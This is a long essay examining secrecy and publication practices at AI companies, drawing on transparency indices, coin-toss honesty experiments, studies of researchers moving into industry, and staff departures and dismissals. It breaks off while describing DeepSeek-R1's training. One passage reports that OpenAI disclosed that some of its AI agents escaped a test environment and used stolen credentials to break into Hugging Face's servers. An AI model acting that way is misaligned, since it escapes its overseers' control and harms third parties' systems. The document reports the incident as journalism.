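Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had also found flaws in some of the codes that protect the internet. *OA联手，挡得住AI这只“灰犀牛”吗？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the companies had told the American government and restricted access to the findings. This secrecy protects the public, at least until people can replace the vulnerable codes. A scorecard that counted every withheld result as a failure of openness would rate this decision the same as hiding an embarrassing test result.

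Some companies also share information about how people use their models. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude and a study of the economic tasks people use it for. Most others reveal very little. No company in the Transparency Index gave detailed figures for how much people use its main model, although that information would help researchers judge AI's effect on jobs.

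Developers usually publish safety test results in a system card, which some call a model card. When OpenAI and Anthropic release a model, they report results on its risks and on how well their safety measures work. Some of those results could embarrass them, so neither company is suppressing all unwelcome findings.

But the companies decide when these documents appear. At an international summit in 2024, Google promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. It said the model beat competing models by "meaningful margins", and told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. The six-page card came three weeks after the release. A later Fortune (2025) article reported that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. OpenAI was also weeks late with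 the system card for Deep Research, its tool for long online investigations.

A late report is less useful than a punctual one, even if it is just as accurate. In the new Gemini's first three weeks, people had to decide whether to rely on it without Google's account of the risks. Members of the public were already using this version, and although Google called it a preview, its risks were the same.

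### Can outsiders check the published tests?

People need more than a published test score to judge whether a company's claim about its model is true. In the Transparency Index, 12 of the 13 developers published results from tests of their model's abilities. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and questions that others would need to repeat those tests, and only IBM did so for tests of risk.

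None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on those questions can score well without understanding the subject, like a student who saw the exam in advance. Checking for overlap and publishing the results would make a company's scores more believable, but it would also reveal something about the company's data and might show that some scores were inflated.

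Developers disclosed much less about risks than about abilities. Only four of the 13 tested for risks before release and published the results at the time: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because high ability scores help sell a model, whereas a published list of dangers could help someone sue the company.

### Is safety research held back?

The gap between tests of ability and tests of risk does not prove that companies suppress safety research, because a company may have run no risk tests. If so, a rule about publication would not fix the failure to do research.

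The accounts from DeepMind are more direct evidence. The former researchers' reported complaint concerned work that was unflattering to Google, and we don't know how much of that work dealt with safety. A paper that makes Gemini look worse than its rivals may well concern safety, for example by showing that Gemini more readily helps users with something dangerous, but it might equally concern arithmetic or translation.

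Sherwood News reports that DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company that cared only about looking better than its rivals would have been eager to publish that. DeepMind may have wanted to give OpenAI time to fix the weaknesses, or to avoid a public quarrel over each other's products. Either reason would have been fairly respectable, but users of OpenAI's models would still have gone without a warning for a while.

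Companies have also tried to limit what other people publish about them. In October 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) described a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Evaluators sometimes see unreleased models and confidential documents, so a company can reasonably ask to check a draft for technical details that would help a competitor. It has a much weaker case for removing a conclusion, because readers have little reason to trust a finding that a safety filter worked if the company could have deleted a finding that it failed.

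Safety results can stay unpublished for ordinary reasons too. An experiment may find nothing interesting, and scientists everywhere tend not to publish such results. An internal reviewer may think the evidence is weak. The researchers may have started testing the next model before anyone had time to write up the results for the last one. Some findings, such as a reliable way to make a chatbot give instructions for a weapon, would be dangerous to publish before the company had fixed the problem.

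If companies hold papers back because the work is weak, flattering and unflattering papers of the same quality should pass internal clearance at about the same rate. If companies are protecting their image, the unflattering papers should wait longer or go unpublished more often. To tell which is true, an outsider would need a list of every paper that staff submitted for clearance, with the date and the decision. A company could give this list to an independent reviewer without revealing any training methods to its competitors.

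## Do people behave differently when they think of themselves as scientists?

Merton thought that scientists behave well largely because other experts can catch them if they don't. But outside experts never see a company's unpublished work, so academic norms can govern it only if they influence researchers even when no outsider is checking. Several experiments have tested something close to this. In them, professionals could earn money by lying about coin tosses that nobody else could see.

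### How identity can change a choice

The theory behind these experiments comes from Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*. Economists usually explain a choice by what people get out of it. Akerlof and Kranton added self-image to the list, so that a person's utility, or wellbeing by their own standards, is

U = U(a, a′, I)

where a is the person's own actions, a′ is other people's actions and I is the person's identity. Identity depends on the social categories people belong to, such as "woman" or "lawyer", and on how closely they follow the behaviour prescribed for those categories. Breaking a prescription causes anxiety and discomfort, which people may give up money to avoid. Mountaineers, for example, put up with cold and danger partly because climbing strengthens their sense of who they are.

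Akerlof and Kranton chose the word "prescription" because economists often used "norm" for a rule that people obey for fear of punishment. People can follow a prescription without that fear, as when a scientist reports an awkward result that nobody would have noticed was missing, because leaving it out would feel unscientific. They also noted that some people have an incentive to manipulate identities, as cigarette advertisers did with the Marlboro man. An employer can have the same incentive.

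Honest people may be more likely to become scientists, so simply comparing scientists with other people can't test the theory. Experimenters instead use priming, which means making a person more aware of one of their identities, usually by asking a few harmless questions. They ask some scientists about their work and others about their private lives. If the assignment is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, and any difference in their later behaviour should come from the questions.

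Drupp, Khadjavi and Voss (2024), in *The Truth-Telling of Truth-Seekers*, describe what priming should do with a short model. A person tosses a coin four times in private and receives money for each tail they report. R_private is the number of tails they would report if they followed only the norms of private life, and R_professional is the number if they followed only those of their profession. Straying from either makes them uncomfortable, and the discomfort grows with the square of the distance. The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much the professional identity counts at that moment. The report that causes the least total discomfort is

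r* = (1 − w)R_private + wR_professional

Suppose a scientist would report 2.5 tails on average under private norms and 2.1 under professional norms. If w, the weight on professional norms, is 0.25 after questions about holidays, the scientist reports an average of 0.75 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 2.1 = 2.4 tails. If w is 0.75 after questions about conferences, the average falls to 2.2.

The change in the report equals the change in w multiplied by the gap between the two norms. Priming therefore has no effect if the questions don't change w or if both identities have the same norm. If the norms of a profession allow more lying than those of private life, thinking about work will make people less honest.

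### Marine scientists toss coins

In the summer of 2016, Drupp and colleagues emailed all 1,930 members of an international organisation for marine science. Most participants lived in Europe or North America. One group answered nine questions about work, such as where they last went for a conference and when they started their PhD. The other group answered matching questions about private life, such as where they last went on holiday and what year they first kissed someone.

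Each participant then tossed a coin four times and received €5 for every tail they reported. The experimenters could not tell whether any individual had lied, but they could compare a group's reports with the results expected by chance. Honest people would report two tails on average, and 6.25 per cent would report four.

The 437 scientists who reported their tosses averaged 2.32 tails, so some of them lied, though far fewer than could have. Those asked the private questions averaged 2.41, and those asked the work questions averaged 2.24. If the questions made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 per cent of the time (p = 0.073), just above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

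The difference was clearer among people who claimed the maximum of four tails. They made up 16.2 per cent of the private group (32 of 198 people) and 9.2 per cent of the work group (22 of 239), with p = 0.028 for the difference. Chance alone should have produced about 12 and 15 such claims, so roughly 20 people in the private group and seven in the work group claimed €20 that they had not won.

Drupp and colleagues also checked whether the questions had brought work to mind. They asked participants to complete word fragments such as "jour___", which could become "journal" or "journey". The work group produced slightly more professional words, 2.89 on average compared with 2.66 (p = 0.053).

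The effect came from people who were not at work. Among the 139 who answered from home, the average fell from 2.53 tails after private questions to 2.10 after work questions (p = 0.008). Among the 252 who answered from their workplace, the questions made no detectable difference. This may be because people at work already think of themselves as scientists, so w is high whatever the experimenters ask.

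But in that case the scientists at work should have been about as honest as those at home who had just answered the work questions. The published averages suggest they were less honest. Participants who did not answer from home, most of whom were at work, reported about 2.33 tails, well above 2.10. A company would need its researchers' scientific identity to keep them honest in the office, and this experiment gives little evidence that it would.

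### The result does not travel well

Drupp and colleagues repeated the experiment in spring 2019 with 864 scientists from around the world. They recruited authors from eight fields, ranging from physics to nursing, and authors who had published in *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS*. They registered their main predictions in advance, which made it harder to adjust them to fit the data.

This time the work questions had no overall effect. Scientists reported 2.35 tails after the private questions and 2.38 after the work questions (p = 0.733). The results varied by region:

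| Region | Scientists | Average after private questions | Average after work questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 145 | 2.35 | 1.99 | 0.031 |
| South-East Asia | 21 | 2.66 | 2.44 | 0.677 |
| Western Europe | 132 | 2.34 | 2.24 | 0.517 |
| Southern Asia | 97 | 2.58 | 2.51 | 0.712 |
| Eastern Europe | 69 | 2.12 | 2.11 | 0.963 |
| Northern Europe | 50 | 2.14 | 2.17 | 0.901 |
| South America | 41 | 2.12 | 2.47 | 0.227 |
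| Western Asia | 33 | 2.71 | 3.06 | 0.388 |
| Africa | 53 | 2.57 | 2.93 | 0.201 |
| Southern Europe | 161 | 2.16 | 2.54 | 0.016 |
| East Asia | 38 | 2.45 | 2.94 | 0.081 |

North American scientists became more honest when they thought about work, as the marine scientists had, but Southern European scientists became less honest. East Asian scientists also became less honest, though the evidence for this is weaker.

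With 11 regions to compare, two or more results would fall below the 5 per cent threshold by chance about one time in ten. The North American result is the more believable of the two because the earlier experiment had predicted it. But many of the marine scientists were European, and Europe showed no such effect the second time. Environmental scientists, whose field is the closest of the eight to marine science, also showed no such effect, averaging 2.29 tails after the private questions and 2.30 after the work questions.

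The priming may have failed. The work group again produced more professional words, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.232). Only the fragment "journ__" showed a clear difference, with 66 per cent of the work group writing "journal" compared with 50 per cent of the private group. One of the new work questions asked participants to name their favourite academic journal, so they may just have remembered the word.

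Drupp and colleagues suggest that scientists also bring their country's standards of honesty to work. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world and counted how many were returned. In countries where people returned fewer wallets, scientists tended to claim more tails (a correlation of −0.50 across 19 countries). R_professional in the model may therefore differ between countries. If so, a company with researchers from 30 countries can't assume that "think like a scientist" means the same thing to all of them.

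Scientists who regarded their profession as honest and unbiased also claimed fewer tails. This view may have made them more honest, or honest scientists may think better of their colleagues.

### Bankers and the trouble with replication

The scientist experiments are modelled on a study of bankers, *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014), which recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. Each employee tossed a coin ten times and could claim about $20 for every win. They received the money only if they had claimed at least as much as a randomly chosen person from a pilot study, a rule meant to imitate the competition in banking.

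Bankers who had first answered questions about their leisure reported winning 51.6 per cent of their coin tosses, close to the 50 per cent expected from honest reporting. Those who had answered questions about their job reported winning 58.2 per cent (p = 0.033), and Cohn and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of them had cheated. Thinking about work had no significant effect on 133 employees from other industries. Questions about banking had no significant effect on 222 students either, so thinking about money probably didn't explain the bankers' behaviour. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the business culture of banking weakened the norm of honesty.

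Vranka and Houdek (2015), in *Many faces of bankers' identity*, accepted the numbers but questioned the conclusion. The public expects bankers to be dishonest, and bankers know it. Questions about their job may have reminded them of this reputation, and they may have seen little point in being honest if people would assume they were dishonest anyway. This could happen even in a bank with an honest culture. Vranka and Houdek also pointed out that no question is neutral. The questions about leisure may have made one group unusually honest, in which case the questions about work may have had no effect.

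The same doubts apply to scientists, who have a better public image. A scientist who behaves more honestly after thinking about work may be living up to that image, regardless of how people in the laboratory behave.

For *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo ran the coin-tossing task with 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. They saw some cheating, but bankers who had thought about their work did not cheat significantly more than the others. This may be because the banks were different. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), the researchers had approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two agreed to take part, both commercial banks.

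Cohn and colleagues emphasized this in their reply, which the Associated Press described in *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (2019). They argued that a bank with a history of misconduct was less likely to let researchers test its staff. The bank they had studied had been involved in several prominent legal disputes and did trading and investment banking as well as private banking. They therefore thought the new study could not show whether their result applied elsewhere, and said they had never meant to accuse all banks. The University of Zurich had already warned against that reading in its summary of the original study.

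The reply is reasonable, but it leaves the original finding hard to test, because the banks most likely to show the effect are also the most likely to refuse to take part. The original study was also small. In the doctoral thesis *Dishonesty*, Rahwan (2022) calculated that an experiment would need more than 170 bankers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported. Small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate its size.

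Other priming studies have the same problem as the one on bankers. Priming was one of the first areas where psychologists noticed that well-known results often disappeared when somebody repeated the experiment. In *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research*, Bartoš examined 286 test results from 99 articles. The analysis suggested that few of the results would hold up in a repeat experiment and that many studies were missing from the published record, presumably because they found no effect.

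### What colleagues do and superiors approve

Priming lasts a few minutes, but colleagues and managers influence a researcher every day. In *To Share or Not to Share?*, a study of 1,251 American life scientists, Haas and Park (2010) found that whether a scientist withheld information from other scientists depended on what their peers did and what their superiors approved of.

This study is more relevant to company secrecy than any coin-toss experiment, because it concerns disclosure between working scientists. It also helps explain why people who accept the same norm can behave differently. A biologist may believe that scientists should share their data, but still learn that refusing is acceptable if the person at the next bench refuses requests and the head of the laboratory approves.

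Haas and Park did not randomly assign scientists to colleagues, so some of the similarity may come from secretive scientists choosing secretive colleagues. But if colleagues and superiors do influence how scientists behave, a company can change how much its researchers share without changing what they believe about science. It can promote managers who prefer secrecy, and new staff may copy the people around them. A research director who praises people for publishing failures may likewise make openness seem normal.

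### From coin tosses to AI companies

None of the coin-toss experiments set out to test staff at frontier AI companies. The nearest comparison is probably Cohn and colleagues' group of 133 employees from outside banking, some of whom worked in information technology. Thinking about their jobs had no significant effect on the tosses they reported. In the global experiment, Drupp and colleagues had expected scientists who did commissioned research for corporations to claim more tails, but found no significant evidence of this. That is mildly reassuring, though a professor with a corporate contract, unlike a company employee, usually still has a university job.

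If the experiment were repeated at an AI company, we don't know whether asking researchers about their employer would make them think of themselves as scientists or as employees. The first work question for the marine scientists was "Who is your current employer?", and many of them would have thought of a university or a research institute. The bankers had to name their bank. A researcher at OpenAI would likewise have to name OpenAI, which might also make her think of its rivals, its next release and the value of her shares.

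A researcher's identities as a scientist and as an employee may prescribe different behaviour. Suppose she has ten test results that make her company's AI model look bad. As a scientist she would put all ten in her draft, but as an employee she would include only two. If both identities count equally, the identity model predicts that she will include six. If the company can raise the weight of her identity as an employee to three quarters, she will include four, even if nobody orders her to leave anything out. Akerlof and Kranton describe experiments in which people favoured strangers who shared nothing with them but a randomly assigned label, and a company can give its staff a much stronger sense of belonging than such a label does.

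Withholding results also differs from lying. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to lie for money, at home as well as at work. A researcher who keeps a training method secret has not lied, and colleagues may see the secrecy as loyalty. The coin tosses are better evidence of whether researchers will make true claims than of whether they will disclose what they know. They are almost no evidence of which projects researchers will agree to work on or which models they will agree to release.

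The sums were small too. A marine scientist could gain at most €20 by lying, and a banker about $200. In one experiment in her thesis, Rahwan raised the maximum reward for online workers from 10 cents to $50, and the wins they reported rose by less than 5 per cent. This suggests small differences in the stakes don't matter much. But a researcher whose shares may be worth millions, or who could lose a visa along with a job, has much more at stake.

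To run such an experiment, researchers would also need a company's permission, and they would probably have the same problem Rahwan and colleagues had with the banks. If only one company agreed, a reassuring result there would be weak evidence about the others.

Finally, a scientist tossing a coin at home decides alone what to report. Company researchers have some of this freedom when they draft a paper, since they can choose whether to mention failed training runs and whether to compare their model with the strongest rival or a weaker one. But the company decides through internal clearance whether anyone outside reads the draft, so a researcher who thinks entirely as a scientist, with w equal to 1, may write an honest paper that is never released.

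## What happens to researchers' conduct when they join a company?

AI researchers who move from universities to companies publish much less than before, although surveys have found little difference between university and company researchers in how much they value sharing. Two studies from 2026 measured this drop from records of what thousands of researchers did at work. These studies are better evidence about companies than the coin-toss experiments are.

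### Fewer papers and more patents

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to census records of their jobs and pay from 2001 to 2021. Because employers report wages, the study could still track researchers who stopped publishing after joining a company. By 2019, 68 per cent of these researchers worked in industry, up from 48 per cent in 2001. Industry's share of AI papers rose much less, from 27 to 32 per cent.

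To see how moving to industry affects a researcher's output, Akcigit and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in one group with the change in a similar group. Simply comparing people before and after the move would be misleading, because any change of job disrupts research. Suppose that researchers who join companies go from four papers a year to two, while researchers who move between universities go from 4 to 3.5. The estimated effect of going to a company is then

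(2 − 4) − (3.5 − 4) = −1.5 papers a year

Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the half paper that both groups lost. This method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount had nobody joined a company. Researchers can show that this assumption is plausible, but they cannot prove it.

The people who left had worked at universities for at least four years and then spent at least four years in industry. The comparison group moved from one university job to another, and the analysis compared people of the same age and field in the same year. All the moves happened between 2004 and 2018. People looking for a new job may neglect the old one, so Akcigit and colleagues ignored the last year before the move and measured changes from the year before that. Their estimates, converted from logarithms, are:

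| Time since the move | Papers per year | Patents per year | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same year | 25% fewer | 3.4 times as many | 34% higher |
| One year | 49% fewer | 13 times as many | 45% higher |
| Two years | 59% fewer | 7.4 times as many | 57% higher |
| Three years | 65% fewer | 6.3 times as many | 63% higher |

The number of papers a researcher publishes probably declines gradually after they join a company, because papers take time to publish. Many of the papers published in their first year there will report work done at the university.

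Akcigit and colleagues report that researchers' patenting rose by 530 per cent after they joined a company, but from a very low base. They had averaged 0.06 patents a year, or about one every 17 years, and the increase brought that to about one every two and a half years. With so few patents to count, the estimate is also very uncertain, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from twice to 18 times the earlier rate. The estimate for papers is much firmer, at between 57 and 71 per cent fewer.

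Before moving, the same researchers averaged 2.09 papers a year. A fall of 65 per cent would mean about 1.35 fewer papers a year for each of them, against a gain of about a third of a patent. A patent applicant also has to describe the invention publicly, but the patent lets its owner stop others from using it. The researchers therefore disclosed less in total, and a smaller share of what they disclosed was free for others to use.

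We can't tell from the figures how much of the missing work is secret. Some of it may be in companies' internal files, but some was never done, because a person hired to improve a product may have little time for research. The study also counts any employer other than a university or similar college as "industry", and many of the older researchers went to work in health care. The 65 per cent is an average for people who leave universities, only some of whom worked for frontier AI companies.

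### From the conference to the company

Miserocchi and colleagues studied a narrower group of employers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. They matched papers from 89 computer-science conferences to the online professional profiles of about 150,000 authors. About 5 per cent of those who finished a PhD in 2005 were working for one of the six companies three years later, compared with 11 per cent of the class of 2020. Over the same period, the share in tenure-track jobs, university posts that can become permanent, fell from 26 to 15 per cent.

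The ICLR conference posts the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so its data can be used to test whether publishing helps people get these company jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues followed about 18,000 authors who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, and papers with middling scores could be either accepted or rejected. Accepted authors still differed from rejected ones in several ways, such as being more likely to have a PhD. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in review scores, age, education, past jobs and past papers.

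Among authors who did not already work for one of the six companies, having a paper accepted raised the chance of working for one by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. For students and postdocs, the increase was more than 9 points by the third year. In this group, acceptance led men to the big companies and women to tenure-track jobs, though the sample included only 728 women at this career stage.

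Peer review helps companies choose researchers, who then publish less after they join. Five years after joining one of the six companies, researchers were publishing about 46 per cent fewer AI papers a year, and 65 per cent fewer papers in the rest of computer science, than they would have if their output had followed that of people who took tenure-track jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate the total loss at roughly 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other papers a year.

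The comparison with tenure-track staff probably makes companies look worse, because people on the tenure track have to publish to keep their jobs. The future company researchers were also publishing more AI papers, and increasing their output faster, before they moved. Miserocchi and colleagues warn that this could bias the estimate either way. The estimate is too high if people wrote extra papers to attract a job offer, since their output would have fallen anyway, and too low if their output would have kept speeding up.

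After joining one of the six companies, researchers wrote fewer papers overall but became more likely to write an AI paper in the top tenth for citations. A company that publishes to recruit has good reason to favour papers that other researchers will notice. In the rest of computer science, the same researchers became less likely to write a highly cited paper.

The move also affected which subjects the public learned about. Within AI, papers on language processing declined least. Outside AI, some of the largest declines were in databases, security, robotics and the study of how people use computers. Miserocchi and colleagues worry most about subjects like security, because a security researcher who might have examined a company's products from outside now works for the company. The researchers broke no academic norm by accepting better-paid jobs, but the public lost some of the people best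 able to check the companies' claims.

### Did the job change them?

Perhaps companies hire people who never cared much about publishing. Roach and Sauermann's *A Taste for Science?* (2010) surveyed more than 400 science and engineering PhD students. Those who preferred a career in industry cared less about publishing and recognition from their peers, and more about salary and access to resources.

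Difference-in-differences removes the simplest version of this problem. Suppose one researcher publishes one paper a year wherever she works, and another always publishes four. If the first joins a company, comparing their output would make it look as if companies reduce publishing. Difference-in-differences would correctly show no effect, because neither researcher's output changed.

The comparison can't separate the effect of joining a company from a change in the researcher's own goals around the time of the move. A professor who is tired of writing papers and wants to build something may join a company for that reason, and would have published less even if she had stayed. Akcigit and colleagues found no sign that the two groups were already diverging before they changed jobs, which is reassuring, but a check on earlier years can't detect a decision made in the year of the move.

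A better test would follow researchers who go back to a university. If they soon publish as much as they used to, the company was probably limiting how much they published. There should be enough people to study, since only about 70 per cent of the AI researchers who left universities stayed in industry over the next five years.

The answer matters for governance, even though the public sees fewer papers either way. If the job changes what people do, companies employ many researchers who would rather publish and might press their managers to allow it. If companies mostly attract people who don't mind secrecy, few employees will object to it.

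Both studies also cover only moves made by 2018. The last moves in Akcigit and colleagues' data were that year, and Miserocchi and colleagues needed five years of records after each move, with data ending in 2023. Some of these researchers joined companies more than a decade before Google published the Transformer, and all of them moved before Anthropic existed and years before DeepMind introduced its six-month embargo. The fall in publishing therefore began while the big companies were still fairly open. It may be steeper for someone who joins a frontier AI company today, but neither study measures that.

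### What researchers say they value

A survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, published in 2021, found that those in universities and those in industry did not differ significantly in how important they thought sharing was. If companies changed researchers' values, or hired only people with different ones, we would expect the two groups to disagree about openness.

A team at University College London later ran a much larger survey, first reported in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). In the summer of 2024 it emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv and received 4,260 usable responses. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues compared the answers by type of employer. Researchers in companies were more likely than the others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Seven per cent of them named hype as their greatest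 worry about AI, compared with 4 per cent of the others.

The two groups gave similar answers to some questions. Forty-seven per cent of academic researchers and 43 per cent of those in industry thought companies should train AI models only on text and images whose creators have explicitly agreed to it. Two thirds of all respondents thought the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects on the world. Most wanted advanced AI models to be open source, though the survey did not define the term.

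These small differences in opinion can't easily explain a 65 per cent fall in papers. The most obvious possible causes are what the employer permits and what it rewards. A researcher may believe in sharing her work and still write no papers because her manager promotes people for improving the product.

The surveys can't settle this, however. Both teams found their respondents through published papers or preprints, so they were unlikely to reach someone who had spent years at a company without publishing anything. Only 23 per cent of the London respondents worked in industry or government, and possibly few of those worked at a frontier AI company. Respondents can also say that sharing is important without giving anything up for it. The research on job offers is more informative here because it examined what scientists would give up to publish, and many in industry would give up nothing.

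Even a widely held opinion may have no effect on a company's policy. If 43 per cent of industry researchers want creators to give explicit permission, some of them presumably work for companies that don't ask for it. To govern those companies, the researchers would have to make it damaging to ignore them, either by leaving or by causing trouble inside.

### Leaving DeepMind

Google DeepMind is a useful test of the first kind of pressure, because it tightened its publication rules and then lost many well-known researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, August 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, of public information on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2025,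 the ratio was 22 at Anthropic and 5.7 at OpenAI.

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that the decline coincided with the stricter rules. His researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research, which is plausible because the freedom to publish had long helped big companies recruit academics.

The timing is weak evidence, though. Zeki's starting point is almost two years before the Financial Times reported the rules, and we can't tell from two figures three years apart when the fall began. The ratio can also fall because a company hires fewer people, even if departures don't rise.

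Where people went after leaving DeepMind suggests that most of them did not leave mainly to publish. Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. On the 2025 Transparency Index, Anthropic scored only slightly better than Google, while Meta and OpenAI scored worse. The index measures what companies disclose about their models, not how readily they approve papers, so a researcher might still find it easier to publish at one of these companies. But someone who left mainly for the freedom to publish would have had better options, such as a university.

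Five current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the departures. They said rivals were offering large sums, and shares in OpenAI and Anthropic could become very valuable once the companies went public. Morale was low, and staff were frustrated by Google's position in the AI race. One former engineer said that people who came before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then had to build products. This complaint is about which research the company does, so a more generous publication policy would not resolve it. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left.

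Two departures in June 2026 show how hard it is to tell why researchers leave a company. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Neither publicly explained his decision. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, doubts that money was the main reason, since both were already rich. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper several times, thinks Jumper probably saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic. Shazeer had left Google before, in 2021, because he thought it was too slow to turn its research into products, which is nearly the opposite of what an academic would complain about.

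Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5 per cent on the Monday after the news, which Kahn attributes to the two departures. Researchers this sought-after could therefore put pressure on a company if they left over its publication rules and said so. If they leave without giving a reason, managers can draw whatever conclusion suits them. Google had already responded to rivals' offers by giving some researchers share options that they could cash in sooner, which may cost it less than giving up its secrets.

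Publication rules probably contributed to DeepMind's losses, though we can't tell from the evidence how much. They seem to have mattered less than money and the turn towards products.

### Speaking up inside OpenAI

Researchers who leave a company can also weaken the position of colleagues who stay. According to The Next Web, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team that October, when the team's leader resigned. The work may have continued elsewhere in the company, but the researchers who remained had lost senior allies who could argue for it.

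Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what researchers could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. In this one former employee's account, internal clearance protects the company's image as well as its trade secrets.

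In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute goes back to July, when OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

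The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), a summary of the coverage, relays OpenAI's first statement that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". They had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not say what the material was or who had received it.

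The researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), which reports both sides. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitment to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term business interests.

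OpenAI denied this. It said that its investigation had found violations of clear policies, that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required a high degree of trust.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. OpenAI has secrets worth protecting, including some that would be dangerous if misused, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. A company can also write its rules so broadly that almost any useful conversation with an evaluator breaks one of them. Both accounts could be partly true. The three researchers may have broken a rule while doing what they understood to be their job, and the company may have punished them more harshly because they were inconvenient.

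The case concerns the truth of a company's claims more than its willingness to publish. METR was there to establish what had happened, and an evaluator depends on employees who know where the records are and can explain them. Merton's organised scepticism assumes that experts can question one another freely, but a company decides which answers its experts may give and can fire them over those answers.

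The three researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if the company was right to dismiss them. An employee who gets a question from METR will know that three colleagues lost their jobs over what they shared. Unless OpenAI has told its staff more than it has told the public, she won't know what OpenAI found unacceptable about it, and her safest course will be to say as little as possible.

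## What does peer review make a company reveal or correct?

A company controls which papers its researchers submit, but outside reviewers can then ask it to disclose more than it planned. DeepSeek answered many such requests before *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model in September 2025. *Nature* also published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3 in 2024, although a reviewer had asked repeatedly for the code and never got it.

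### From submission to decision

At a journal, an editor first decides whether a submission is worth reviewing. *Nature* turns most papers away at this stage. If the paper passes, the editor invites a few experts, called referees, who usually work unpaid and anonymously. Each referee writes a report on whether the evidence supports the claims, what the authors have left out and which further experiments they should run. The authors answer every point by changing the paper or explaining why they won't. The editor may send revised versions back to the referees several times before making a decision.

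Referees only advise the editor, who can overrule them, and a company that dislikes their requests can withdraw the paper. Their power therefore depends partly on whether the editor is willing to lose the paper.

AI conferences review papers in a single round with fixed dates. Several reviewers score each paper, and the authors have about a week to reply, which leaves a company no time to run a large new experiment if a reviewer asks for one. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, then recommends a decision to the programme chairs. Conferences also hide the authors' names from reviewers, though reviewers can guess where a paper came from if it describes a model trained on thousands of chips.

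### What changed in the DeepSeek-R1 paper

R1 is a "reasoning" model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepSeek trained it by trial and error. For each maths or coding problem, the model wrote 16 answers. Leaving aside a second reward for correct layout, each answer earned a reward r of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. DeepSeek then adjusted the model to make the better answers more likely, using the score

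A = (r − average r of the 16 answers) / standard deviation of r

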